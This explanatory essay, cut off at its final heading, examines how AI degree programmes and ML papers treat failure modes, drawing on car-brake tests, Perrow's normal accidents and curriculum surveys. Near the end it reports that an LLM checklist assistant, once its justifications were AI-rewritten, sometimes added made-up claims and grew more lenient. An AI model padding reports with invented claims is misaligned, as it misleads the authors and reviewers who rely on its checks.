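# How little users and AI researchers are taught about the limits of complex computer systems, and what this does to deployment decisions

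## Failure modes, complex systems and deployment decisions

Hospitals, law firms and households now use artificial intelligence (AI) for work in which a wrong answer can do harm. The people who build, buy and use these tools have to judge where they will fail, and a common complaint is that they get little training in how to do this. The complaint matters most if the lack of training leads to worse decisions, but that is a separate question, because people also release and trust faulty tools for reasons that have little to do with what they know.

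Pedestrian automatic emergency brakes, a feature of many new cars, show why the judgement is hard. They use sensors, often cameras and radar, to detect a person in the road, and stop the car if the driver does not react in time. For *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the American Automobile Association drove four recent models at 40 km/h towards a dummy crossing the road, five times in each condition. The Honda Accord stopped every time by day, but at night it avoided the dummy in only two of five runs. When the dummy wore the reflective clothing that road workers wear, the Accord hit it in all five night runs, at full speed and without a warning.

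Five runs is a small sample, and these brakes have improved. No car avoided the dummy at night in AAA's 2019 tests, while in 2025 the four models together avoided it in 60% of night runs with ordinary clothing. But a driver could hardly guess when the brakes would still fail. The Toyota Camry stopped in every run, the Chevrolet Malibu did better at night when the dummy wore reflective clothing, and the Tesla Model 3 did slightly worse by day than in the dark.

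For years, daytime ratings hid how poorly some automatic pedestrian braking systems work at night. *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, lists 12 vehicles that scored poorly in the institute's first night test, eight of which held one of the two top daylight ratings. On real roads, cars with automatic pedestrian braking had over a quarter fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but no fewer at night on unlit roads. About three-quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen at night.

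A *failure mode* is a specific way in which a system can go wrong. Examples include an automatic brake failing to stop a car before it hits a person in reflective clothing after dark, and a chatbot giving a confident false answer. A *complex system* is one whose behaviour comes from many interacting parts, so that checking each part does not show how the whole will behave. For the brake, the parts include the sensors, the software, the headlights and the driver's attention. A *deployment decision* is a choice to release a system, to adopt it in an organisation, or to rely on it for a task. Honda made one when it sold the car, a company makes one when it buys a fleet of them, and a driver makes one when relying on the brake while glancing at a phone at dusk. A road worker in a reflective jacket has no part in these decisions but can be hit if they are wrong.

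### Working parts, failing systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The book opens with an example, summarised in Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, of someone who misses an interview. The coffee pot cracks, the car keys are locked in the house, the neighbour's car will not start, and a bus strike removes the last way to get there. Each failure is trivial and had a backup, so no single one explains the missed interview.

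Perrow singled out two properties, *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling*. Interactive complexity means that separate failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for and operators cannot readily understand. Tight coupling means there is little slack, so trouble in one part reaches the others before anyone can step in. In the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow treats a dam as tightly coupled but simple, because everyone can see what happened when it breaks. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a bad decision can wait. A nuclear plant has both properties. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the four alone. Together the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things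 worse by following their training.

Interactions between parts also make a common way of estimating risk unreliable. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026; AUC is a standard accuracy score) describes organisations that multiply the small failure probabilities of individual parts and then ignore the tiny result. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 100 uses. If the failures are independent, the safeguards fail together once in 10,000 uses. If a single fault can disable both, they may fail together close to once in 100 uses, and inspecting either safeguard alone would not reveal this.

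The physician Richard Cook came to similar conclusions with hospitals in mind. His *How Complex Systems Fail* makes 18 short points, including that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its components. Such a system always contains hidden faults. A disaster requires several of them to combine, and staff usually catch the trouble first, so a partly broken system can look healthy for a long time. The list is based on experience and includes no data. Still, it explains why a clean record is weak evidence of safety, and why Cook thinks operators need contact with failure to form "calibrated views of the hazards".

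*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) applies Perrow's two properties to AI in organisations, where a model's output can pass quickly through automated steps into decisions that are hard to reverse. A plausible but wrong output can get through review and publication even though each step works as intended, and the error may go unnoticed because a false sentence in a report looks just like a true one. This is an argument by analogy, however, and Perrow also recorded a case that turned out better than many had feared. The year 2000 date bug caused many computer failures, but after extensive repairs they stayed isolated from one another.

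Success in one setting is also poor evidence of success in another. Kroll and colleagues recount how Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was enough to justify putting it in the 737 MAX. In the new aircraft, the subsystem had key differences that pilots were not told about, and fatal crashes followed. The same problem occurs in *machine learning* (ML), which means building programs by fitting them to data instead of writing out their rules. *Tutorial* (Saria and Subbaswamy, 2019), an overview of safe and reliable ML for a computer science conference, cites a model that diagnosed pneumonia well from one hospital's chest X-rays but did significantly worse at two other hospital networks. Data leakage, an error in which developers build or test a model with information it would not have in real use, can make a model's score too high even before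 the model is moved to a new setting.

Saria and Subbaswamy wrote that their field "fundamentally lacks a framework for reasoning about failures", unlike the engineering disciplines behind bridges and nuclear plants. Lecturers can hardly teach a framework that their field does not have, though Saria and Subbaswamy were describing methods and had not surveyed what courses teach.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear and automotive engineering to define twelve measures for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. One measure, consistency, describes how uniform an agent's results are when it repeats the same task. If an agent completes a task in a share *p* of repeated attempts, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², and its overall consistency is the mean across tasks. An agent that always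 succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth has an accuracy of 90% and a consistency of 1. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten on every task also has an accuracy of 90%, but its consistency is 0.64. A user can learn not to give the first agent the task it fails, but has no such rule for the second. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, though the tests used only two *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test questions for scoring and comparing models.

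Researchers disagree about whether anyone can learn to foresee failures in complex systems. Perrow held that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and that society should abandon, shrink or redesign the most dangerous of them. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) call this too pessimistic in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They object that the only engineering remedy Perrow considers is redundancy, which they agree adds complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Other remedies, such as removing a hazard or loosening the links between parts, make a system simpler. Hazard analysis, a structured procedure for listing how a system could cause harm before anyone uses it, can prevent whole classes of accident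 without predicting each one.

If Perrow is right about a particular system, no course would have let anyone foresee its accidents, but if Dulac and colleagues are right, there is a skill that training could teach. Even Perrow thought most accidents were avoidable, and he attributed Chernobyl, Bhopal and the Challenger disaster to large mistakes by designers, managers and workers. Kroll and colleagues instead attribute Chernobyl to an interaction between parts that worked as their designers had imagined.

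### Why people overrate their understanding

People tend to think they understand devices better than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this effect, called the *illusion of explanatory depth*, in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they tried to explain the items than before. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, of facts such as national capitals, or of procedures such as cooking pasta.

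One likely reason is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works, usually because they want to pair it with a phone, not learn about radio waves. People may be more prone to this confusion with chatbots than with most machines, since operating a chatbot takes only ordinary language.

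The falling ratings are harder to interpret. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* reports experiments in which people who explained one thing, such as a zipper, also lowered their ratings for unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Part of the drop may therefore be a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap. People can also know a tool's limits without knowing its mechanism, as when a driver knows that the brake can miss people in the dark but doesn't understand radar. The illusion probably affects deployment decisions indirectly, because someone who thinks they understand a tool has little reason to look for its failure modes. This is an inference, since Rozenblit and Keil measured people's opinions of their own knowledge and not their choices about tools.

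Those choices can go wrong in two ways. *Overreliance* is accepting a system's wrong outputs, and *underreliance* is rejecting its correct ones. A driver who stops watching the road at night because they expect the car to brake is overrelying on it. A driver who permanently turns off automatic braking after a false alarm is underrelying on it and loses its benefit during the day.

*Calibration* is how closely someone's estimate of a system's reliability matches its actual reliability. Knowing the average is not enough. Suppose a chatbot answers 99% of easy questions correctly and 59% of hard ones, and nine in ten questions are easy. A user who believes it is right 95% of the time is correct about the average but trusts it far too much on the hard questions.

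A model's stated confidence is only a partial guide to whether it has got a task right. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether tasks that a model rates at 80% succeed 80% of the time, and whether the model is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. Recent models had improved noticeably on the first test. On the second, which is harder to fake, they had not improved noticeably on one of the two benchmarks, and some of the newest had got worse.

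### Design, licences and warnings

Societies rarely leave people to judge dangerous products unaided. They require makers to build the product safely, restrict it to licensed users, or require warnings and instructions. American rules on medical devices combine licensing with instructions. By default, a device must come with directions that let a layperson use it safely. Under the eCFR, the online text of US federal regulations, directions may be inadequate if they omit a purpose for which people commonly use the device, even if the maker did not intend it. Some devices are unsafe without expert supervision however good the directions are, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prescription devices* (2024) reserves these for licensed practitioners. A general-purpose chatbot fits this scheme badly because its common uses are too varied for a short list and most people use it without supervision.

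Safe design requires the least from users, and warnings require the most. Dulac and colleagues give examples of safe design, such as plugs and sockets shaped to reduce wiring errors, and interlocks, which block a dangerous step until some condition holds. AAA relies on a warning when it advises drivers to stay vigilant and not to rely on the brake alone. This is sensible, but Kroll and colleagues point to research showing that people make poor backups for automation, because their attention fades when they are not in control. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car failed to recognise a cyclist and killed her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in that position, who takes the blame for a larger system's failure.

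All of these protections still depend on knowledge. A licence is only as good as the training behind it, and a warning helps only a reader who can act on it. Safe design relies on engineers, rather than users, to know how the product fails.

### Two claims and their rivals

The claim that poor training leads to bad deployment decisions has two parts. The first is that people who build, buy and use AI tools have not learned to work out how those tools fail. Degree requirements, published papers and surveys can provide evidence for or against this. The second is that deployment decisions are worse as a result. Supporting this requires evidence that the person deciding lacked some piece of knowledge, would have chosen differently with it, and had the power to do so. Experiments that compare trained and untrained people are the best test. Case histories are weaker evidence, partly because, as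 Cook stresses, warning signs look obvious once the outcome is known.

Kroll and colleagues describe two failures that differ in whether more training could have helped. In the first, an American healthcare model selected patients for extra care by using past costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. Its developers were worried about bias but did not see that their choice of stand-in had introduced it. Training in how to trace a failure might well have helped them. In the second, the 1986 Challenger launch, engineers knew that cold weather raised the risk and repeatedly warned of it. Their warnings were overridden because of pressure at NASA and its contractor, so teaching the engineers more would not have changed the outcome.

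That kind of pressure is part of the first rival explanation, *incentives*, in which people take risks that their employer rewards. *Haste* is closely related. The US Navy cut safety work from the overhaul of the submarine USS Scorpion to get it back into service sooner, and later lost it. *Product design* can leave a hard judgement to a user who has no means of making it. With *missing feedback*, the person who could act never learns of a failure, or learns of it and doesn't change what they do. After a stress test showed that Silicon Valley Bank was exposed to rising interest rates, the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model. It collapsed about two and a half years later. A chatbot user who never finds out that an answer was false has a milder form of the same problem. Any of these could lead a well-trained person to make a bad decision. They can also cause the lack of training,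 since a company in a hurry is unlikely to send its staff on courses.

Perrow warned that if investigators can blame the operators, the system seems to need only "new or better trained operators", and its owners avoid a costly overhaul. At Three Mile Island, the training was part of the problem, because the designers had not imagined the situation the operators faced. Kroll and colleagues are more hopeful about some kinds of teaching. They cite research in which team training substantially improved safety where it helped staff overcome barriers of rank and share an understanding of the system's state. But they add that a junior pilot's override will stand only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

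## What AI degrees require students to learn

Published degree requirements are the easiest evidence to check on what future AI specialists learn. Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (*Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, 2026) searched the websites of 569 American universities, which produced 86% of the country's computer science graduates in 2023. They used a *large language model* (LLM), an ML system trained on text that produces text, to pick out the relevant pages, then checked by hand what type of programme each page described. By April 2026 they had found 73 AI majors and 89 AI minors. Complete requirements were public for 66 of the majors and 87 of the minors.

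Of these majors, 92% require a general AI course and 77% require a machine learning course. The few that don't require a general course all require machine learning. An AI ethics course is compulsory in 37.9% of majors, about the same share as for language processing. Minors have far fewer requirements. Of the 87 minors, 78.2% require a general AI course, 24.1% require an ethics course, and 59 list only one compulsory course.

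Muzny and colleagues sorted the AI courses into thirteen types, such as robotics, computer vision and final projects. No type covers safety, testing or reliability, so a compulsory course on how AI systems fail would have fallen under "miscellaneous" or perhaps under ethics. The ethics figure is therefore the closest available substitute for a count of such courses, but it is a poor one, because an ethics course can spend a term on privacy, copyright and job losses without asking students to work out how a particular model would fail.

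The figures could also overstate the gap. A good ML course may teach students how a high test score can mislead. The average major also requires about 19 of its 120 credits in computer science outside AI, and some of that may be software testing. The figures cover only undergraduate degrees, and working researchers may have learned failure analysis during a doctorate or on the job. The survey shows that most AI majors do not require an ethics course, but not how many teach failure analysis.

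### Twelve hours out of 270

More detail is available for ordinary computer science degrees, because professional societies publish teaching guidelines for them about once a decade. Kumar, Raj and colleagues (2024) wrote the latest edition, *Computer Science Curricula 2023*, for three such societies, including the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). It lists the topics that every graduate must know, with an estimate of the teaching time each needs. The total is 270 hours, including 55 for mathematics and statistics, 43 for basic programming and 12 for AI, of which four are for machine learning.

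Those four hours include some material on how models fail. Kumar and colleagues want every student to appreciate the importance of understanding what a model is doing and what its shortcomings are. They also suggest that students should be able to explain how a faulty evaluation leads to inaccurate reports of a model's performance. But the four hours cover nine topics, including data preparation, neural networks and ethics, so each gets less than half an hour on average.

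Software engineering, which covers building and maintaining programs in teams, gets six core hours of its own, including one for testing. The unit on software reliability, which covers failure modes, gets no core hours. Two hours are recommended for departments that choose to teach software engineering in depth, but even there, how to tell dependent failures from independent ones is an optional topic. Engineers need to know this to avoid wrongly multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards that a single fault can disable.

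Students may learn about the subject elsewhere. The guidelines have separate units on system reliability and on fault tolerance in operating systems, and the security core requires every student to evaluate a system for possible attacks. Security training builds a valuable habit of looking for weaknesses, but it teaches students to imagine an adversary. Many AI failures don't involve one, such as when the pneumonia model did worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

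The 2013 edition gave slightly more time to failure. ACM's *SE*, the software engineering part of that edition, lists four hours on testing and one on reliability in a second tier of core topics, and departments had to cover at least 80% of that tier. Kumar and colleagues later shrank the core so that departments could specialise, and in software engineering they favoured skills that graduates would use immediately. They add that leaving a topic out of the core reflects a choice of focus, not a judgement that it lacks value.

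It is unclear how much of this is taught. Muzny and colleagues found no record of a university that had adopted the guidelines as a whole. ACM has agreed to consider giving AI more core hours in the next edition, but a department could easily spend the extra hours on newer kinds of model.

### Software engineers and health specialists

Engineers who build a model into a product often influence its failures as much as the people who train it do. In *Teaching Machine Learning to Software Engineers*, Kahani and Jaskolka (2026) compiled a list of ML-related topics for such engineers from 36 papers and 11 practitioner sources. They compared the list with the compulsory courses of five software engineering degrees in North America, Europe, Asia and Australia, and dropped the topics the degrees consistently covered. Only one of the five degrees had a compulsory course with "artificial intelligence"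 in its title. Kahani and Jaskolka then asked 36 instructors from 36 universities whether their programmes covered the remaining topics.

More than half said their programme adequately covered evaluation metrics, the formulas for scoring a model. Fewer than a quarter said the same of monitoring and debugging a model in use, or of the quality attributes specific to ML systems, such as robustness. At least half thought these topics belonged in the degree. If the answers are typical, many software engineers learn how to score a model before release but not how to notice when it stops working after release.

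The instructors in Kahani and Jaskolka's study may not be typical, because they were recruited through LinkedIn and X and had to know some AI already. Support for the new topics may be weaker among other teachers. The instructors' account of the obstacles is probably more reliable, since they face them every year. They said few colleagues know both ML and software engineering, teaching materials are scarce, and degrees are already so full that new ML content could displace essential software engineering.

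Health AI is a useful comparison because its programmes do teach ethics. *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education Programs* (Giancotti, Santucci and colleagues, 2026) examined the advertised content of 36 degrees, certificates and courses at 21 American universities. Ethics appeared in 29 (80.6%), but data provenance appeared in only eight (22.2%) and in none of the seven master's degrees. The paper defines data provenance as how health data come to exist, including who is missing from the records and how clinical routine shapes them, and what this prevents a model from learning.

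Provenance is close to failure analysis. For example, asking what spending records measure might have exposed the flaw in the healthcare model that used past costs as a stand-in for medical need. Of the 29 programmes that advertised ethics, 22 did not advertise provenance, which confirms that an ethics requirement is a weak sign that students learn to trace failures.

Giancotti and colleagues read only public descriptions and treated any topic not mentioned as not taught. They argue that the real gaps are probably larger than the ones they measured, because marketing tends to overstate socially valued topics. This is plausible for ethics, which they counted as covered if a description mentioned fairness, privacy or regulation at all. It is less convincing for provenance, a technical topic that a short course description could easily leave out. Coverage also depends on the definition used,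 ranging from 16.7% under the narrowest to 30.6% under the broadest.

### Why failure analysis stayed outside

Machine learning and safety engineering developed as separate fields. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an expert committee's report on systems such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, describes two communities with different methods, standards and cultures. Safety engineers begin with hazard analysis. They also use *failure mode and effect analysis*, in which they go through a system part by part and ask how each part could fail and what would follow. The committee found that ML researchers generally do not use this method or write formal specifications of what a system should do.

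One reason is that the methods fit ML badly. An ordinary component has a written specification, so an engineer can list the ways the component might depart from it. The National Academies committee explains that an ML component's specification is its training data, which can never cover every situation. The committee mentions a program for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. No designer had written that rule into the program, so a part-by-part review of the design would probably have missed it.

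University departments reinforced the separation between computing subjects. Kumar and colleagues write that the 2001 curriculum guidelines were the first to cover only computer science, while software engineering and computer engineering got their own. Cybersecurity got its own guidelines in 2017, but AI stayed within computer science. Each split gave a growing subject more room, but also made it easier for students to graduate in one subject without learning the practices of another.

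ML researchers organised their field around benchmarks. ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, gave them a common test and spurred the methods that transformed computer vision. Shared tests have greatly helped progress, but the National Academies committee observes that researchers usually evaluate a model only for its accuracy on the task and have largely neglected resilience, meaning how well a system copes with or recovers from conditions nobody predicted. Publication incentives also encourage this narrow focus on accuracy.

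An average score can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose a car's vision system makes an error in 0.1% of situations on open road and 5% of situations at pedestrian crossings. If 99% of the journey is on open road and 1% is at crossings, the system's overall accuracy is about 99.85%. Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a committee member, as saying that ML researchers have generally cared about average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

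The two fields also accept very different error rates. The committee puts the best accuracy on ImageNet at 97%, and says that safety-critical systems commonly have to keep their error rate to one in a billion. Three errors in a hundred is 30 million times that rate. Redundancy could close the gap if classifiers failed independently, since six that each err 3% of the time would all be wrong on less than one image in a billion. But classifiers trained on similar photographs are likely to fail on the same images. The committee suggests adding different kinds of sensor, such as radar, which can work when a camera does not. To judge whether that is enough, an engineer has to understand dependent failures, the topic that the curriculum guidelines make optional.

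Rapid growth makes it harder to add new teaching. Kumar and colleagues report that fast-rising enrolment has strained computer science departments, which also struggle to hire and keep staff because people with advanced degrees are in high demand. Muzny and colleagues found 62 AI majors at the end of January 2026 and 73 in April. A department opening a major this quickly will tend to build it from courses it can already staff, and the instructors in Kahani and Jaskolka's survey said few people could teach across the two fields.

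People generally don't need a licence to build an ML system either, so no licensing exam sets a minimum for degrees to meet. Researchers who experiment on people, by contrast, must certify that they have completed training in protecting their subjects, and a board reviews their plans in advance. The National Academies committee would like similar planning and oversight for groups that want to deploy ML in safety-critical systems. It is unknown whether a licence would improve teaching. It could also entrench outdated methods, in a field where the guidelines urge lecturers to keep checking whether the curriculum is current.

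None of these studies measures how much each cause contributes. The shortage of teachers and time has the most direct support, because instructors reported it themselves. The separation of the fields and the focus on benchmarks are more historical explanations, and they partly account for why so few people can teach the subject.

### Two design philosophies

The National Academies committee concluded that putting ML safely into physical systems requires "a new engineering discipline" that draws on both ML and safety engineering. The committee's chair, the engineer George Pappas, told Frueh that safety engineers restrict the domain in which a system operates until it is as safe as they want, while ML researchers try to build a model that generalises across all environments. The new discipline would have to combine these two design philosophies.

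A driver-assistance system designed only for motorways, in daylight and good weather, follows the safety engineers' approach. Its makers can study a limited set of conditions closely and design the system not to operate outside them. The drawback is that the system must detect when it has left those conditions. If it uses ML to detect fog, for instance, the detector will sometimes be wrong too.

Generalising is useful because one model can serve many purposes without its makers having to foresee every use. But some situations will always be missing from the training data. Dietterich told Frueh that ML systems tend to fail when they are given unfamiliar inputs, and that organisations need a process for detecting novelties, collecting data on them and retraining the model. The limits of a model that can handle many situations can also be harder to find, because there is no clear point at which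 a user should stop trusting it.

The committee outlines how engineers might combine the two approaches. They would divide the system's domain into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and estimate the risk of each by multiplying how likely it is by how much harm an error would do. They would then collect training data for each scenario and demand much lower error rates where the harm is worse, instead of minimising the average error. A separate team would gather its own data to test the result. The committee also wants new benchmarks based on this method, so ML researchers could keep the benchmarking practice that has served them well.

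To teach all this, the committee calls for graduate courses that combine ML design with systems safety, security and cooperation between people and machines. However, some of the assumptions behind an ML component cannot be checked before release, including the assumption that its training data vary in all the ways that matter. The committee's long list of research gaps also suggests that the field still has only parts of the framework that Saria and Subbaswamy found missing in 2019, so training is lacking partly because some of what it should cover is not yet settled.

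Researchers already know that models learn misleading shortcuts, perform worse when conditions change, and have weaknesses where their training data has gaps. Lecturers could teach students to look for these failure modes now, even without a method that guarantees finding them all.

The committee's conclusions apply most directly to machines that can injure people. The committee did not focus on chatbots and other purely digital systems, although it acknowledged that their failures can cause harm. Extending its advice to them is reasonable but difficult, because a general-purpose chatbot is an extreme case of the second philosophy, in that nobody could list all the scenarios in which people use one.

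### Courses that already exist

Some universities do teach students to look for failures. In HST.953, a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students work alongside intensive care clinicians to understand how the data in a patient's record came about. Students in PHC 3621, at the University of Florida, spend a semester studying whose data developers use and how biased data lead to discriminatory algorithms. Giancotti and colleagues take such courses as evidence that the gaps elsewhere reflect choices about what to teach. Their argument is persuasive for data provenance, where teaching material already exists, but less so for methods that researchers have yet to work out. The collaboration with clinicians in HST.953 is also unusual, since only five of their 36 programmes put students in teams that mixed clinical and technical backgrounds or paired them with clinical mentors.

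Textbooks have also begun to cover the subject. Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) has chapters on safety engineering and on complex systems, which would introduce an ML student to ideas like Perrow's.

Training is also available to people who have already graduated. Wevolver's *Engineer training* (2024) advertised a two-day course in Munich, run by the engineering society SAE and the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, on using ML in safety-critical products. The course was meant for safety engineers who needed to learn about ML, not for ML engineers. Jonathan How, another member of the National Academies committee, told Frueh that companies could do more to teach safety to the engineers they already employ. This would reach people who make deployment decisions today, whereas a student who starts a new AI major in 2026 will not graduate for several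 years.

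## How researchers describe the limits of their own papers

ML researchers have to decide in every paper how much to tell readers about where its results might not hold, and for a long time most said little. When Smith, Amershi and colleagues wrote *REAL ML* (2022), they knew of no major ML conference or journal that required a limitations section. They interviewed researchers about what makes limitations hard to write about, and designed exercises to help.

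Smith and colleagues define a limitation as a drawback in the design or execution of research that may affect its findings and claims. They distinguish limitations from research ethics, which concerns harm to people who take part in a study, and from broader impacts, which are the consequences for society when others use the results. Testing a speech recogniser only on Americans is a limitation, because the system may be less accurate for everyone else. Recording the speakers without their consent would breach research ethics, and later use of the system for mass surveillance would be a broader impact. A paper can discuss surveillance at length without mentioning that the team tested the system only on Americans.

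The study had 30 participants and three stages. It began with interviews of 20 people who had written and reviewed ML papers. Each used the latest draft of the exercises to look for limitations in one of their own public papers, as if it had not yet come out. If the paper already listed some, the interviewer encouraged them to find new ones. The next six interviewees knew ML but specialised in subjects such as psychology or research ethics, and might notice habits that ML researchers take for granted. Finally, four more ML researchers worked alone through a near-final version of the exercises, each with a paper they were planning to submit, and answered a survey.

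### What participants found hard

Junior researchers had much more trouble recognising limitations than senior ones. Few published ML papers discuss limitations, so beginners learn to recognise them mainly from their supervisors, which several participants said takes years. Before they saw the exercises, many participants defined a limitation simply as a failure to generalise or a lack of robustness. Two people with more than five years' experience said they had no difficulty recognising limitations, then gave equally narrow definitions. Participants also struggled to choose which limitations to put first when space was short. One reported that ML researchers kept asking for a "Richter scale" of severity.

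Training could help with these problems, but not with the fear of rejection that over half the participants raised. One said that reviewers may reject a paper for mentioning too few limitations or too many. To avoid giving reviewers "fuel", this participant listed only a few, even when aware of others. Another left out limitations that could matter to society because other ML papers don't mention them. A third said that reviewers value work that generalises, so researchers overstate how well theirs does, "even if it isn't necessarily true". These people could already see the limits of their work, so a course on finding them would not have changed what they published.

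The two problems also overlap. Two junior researchers said their supervisors had told them they were naming too many limitations, so part of their training was to name fewer.

### Working through an invented paper

Suppose a team has written a paper about a model that finds 94% of the cracks in its test photographs of concrete bridges.

The team spends about 15 minutes on where limitations might have come from: constraints it couldn't avoid, problems it didn't foresee, and its own decisions. Its funding ended in September, so every photograph shows dry concrete in summer. The model kept mistaking flaking paint for cracks, so the team dropped painted bridges. It also chose to have two engineers mark cracks on the photographs rather than inspect the bridges. Smith and colleagues put this step first because participants who started with a list of types of limitation stuck too closely to its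 examples.

Recognising the limitations takes another half an hour. The team enters each one in a worksheet, with its source and type. The seven types are fidelity to the real problem, generalisability, robustness, reproducibility, resource requirements, tensions between values such as accuracy and interpretability, and vulnerability to mistakes and misuse. The summer photographs limit generalisability, and marking cracks on photographs limits fidelity because the score leaves out cracks too fine to show up.

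The team then spends at least ten minutes on each limitation, asking what it could have done instead and what different readers need to know. It could have borrowed winter photographs from a road authority, though this would have caused a delay, and reviewers will want to know why it didn't. Other researchers need to know that it would be unfair to compare this model with one tested in the rain, and bridge inspectors need to know that nobody has tried the model on wet concrete.

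Researchers spend the last 25 minutes drafting all this. The tool advises them to start with what they know and to label any speculation. The team might write that the model found 94% of the cracks in photographs of dry, unpainted concrete, that they have not tested it on other surfaces, and that they suspect rain would make cracks harder to detect. An inspector could act on that. Saying that the results "may not generalise to other settings" would help little, because it is true of almost any paper.

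All four survey participants agreed that the exercises had left them better prepared to write about the limitations of their work. This doesn't show that they would write better sections, and all four were from the institutions of Smith and colleagues or were close collaborators. The 20 ML researchers in the first stage had volunteered through Twitter, so they were probably more interested in limitations than most of their colleagues. Several participants wanted a version of the exercises for earlier in a project, because knowing the limitations sooner would have changed their decisions.

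### What conferences require

Computer science conferences publish full papers after peer review, so their organisers can require disclosure. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required a broader impact statement, which covered consequences for society rather than flaws in the research. According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), official guidance was limited. In a small survey it cites, researchers regarded the statement as a "burden", and most spent less than two hours on it.

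The following year NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that did cover limitations. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that a paper would not be rejected because its authors answered "no" when asked whether they had described its limitations. Reviewers were to reward candour, not punish it. By 2024 the checklist had 15 questions, which Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) reprint in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*. The first is whether the claims in the abstract and introduction match the paper's contributions, and the second is whether the paper discusses its limitations.

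Language-technology conferences went further and made a limitations section compulsory. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), first introduced its own checklist in *Arr Changes December* (2021). EMNLP 2022 and ACL 2023 then required a limitations section. ACL Rolling Review has required one since December 2023 and rejects papers without it before any reviewer scores them. The section doesn't count towards the page limit, which removes one of the obstacles participants had described to Smith and colleagues.

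Conference organisers know that researchers fear rejection if they disclose limitations. NeurIPS acknowledges in its 2022 guidelines that authors may expect reviewers to use their honesty against them, and promises to instruct reviewers not to. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers not to copy an author's stated limitations into their own list of weaknesses. A reviewer who thinks a stated limitation invalidates the work has to explain why.

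### What authors write when they have to

The rule quickly made limitations sections standard. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) examined 16,067 limitations sections from ACL and EMNLP papers published between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than 10% of papers had one before the rule, compared with 97.8% at EMNLP 2022 and all papers at EMNLP 2025.

At EMNLP 2025, the median limitations section was 139 words long, and the average one covered about three types of limitation, which leaves fewer than 50 words for each. The most common type by then was limited scope, such as testing only small models. It appeared in about 30% of sections in 2020 and over 65% in 2025. Even if such statements are routine, readers can still use them to see exactly what the evidence covers.

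Other habits are less helpful. Thaeprasit and colleagues used an LLM to label each statement, and it agreed with human labellers about as well as the humans agreed with one another. When authors followed a limitation with a different kind of statement, 40% of those statements were about future work, compared with the 33% expected if the order were random. Authors also put strong results just before a limitation more often than chance would predict. In 2025, 90 papers had a limitations section that contained no limitations. Some of these proposed an extension as future work without admitting that the present study lacked it. Researchers who read 60 papers by hand for *LimGen* (2024) also found many that presented future plans as limitations.

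Much of the vocabulary is standard too. Words such as "bias", "dataset" and "generalizability" are so common in these sections that *BAGELS* (2025), which presents a dataset of limitations, seeks a scoring method that does not reward a text for containing them. Thaeprasit and colleagues compared 29 research areas and found that about 97% of the pairings of an area with a type of limitation did not differ significantly from the field's average. They take this as a sign of uniformity. However, they made over a thousand comparisons and applied a strict correction, which can hide real differences in small areas. The differences they did find made sense. For instance, papers on efficient models mentioned sensitivity to technical settings 3.5 times as often as expected.

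So the rule has produced some real disclosure and a lot of formulaic writing. It is harder to tell whether the disclosed limitations are the important ones, because Thaeprasit and colleagues could study only what authors chose to write.

Software may make formulaic answers easier to produce. Goldberg and colleagues offered NeurIPS authors an LLM assistant that checked their checklist answers against the paper, and authors submitted 234 papers to it. In a later survey, which received only 78 responses, over 70% of respondents found the assistant useful. But it became more lenient when Goldberg and colleagues used AI to rewrite the justifications, sometimes adding made-up claims. Authors can therefore use a tool like this to hide gaps in their papers as well as to find them.

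### Unable to see, or unwilling to say
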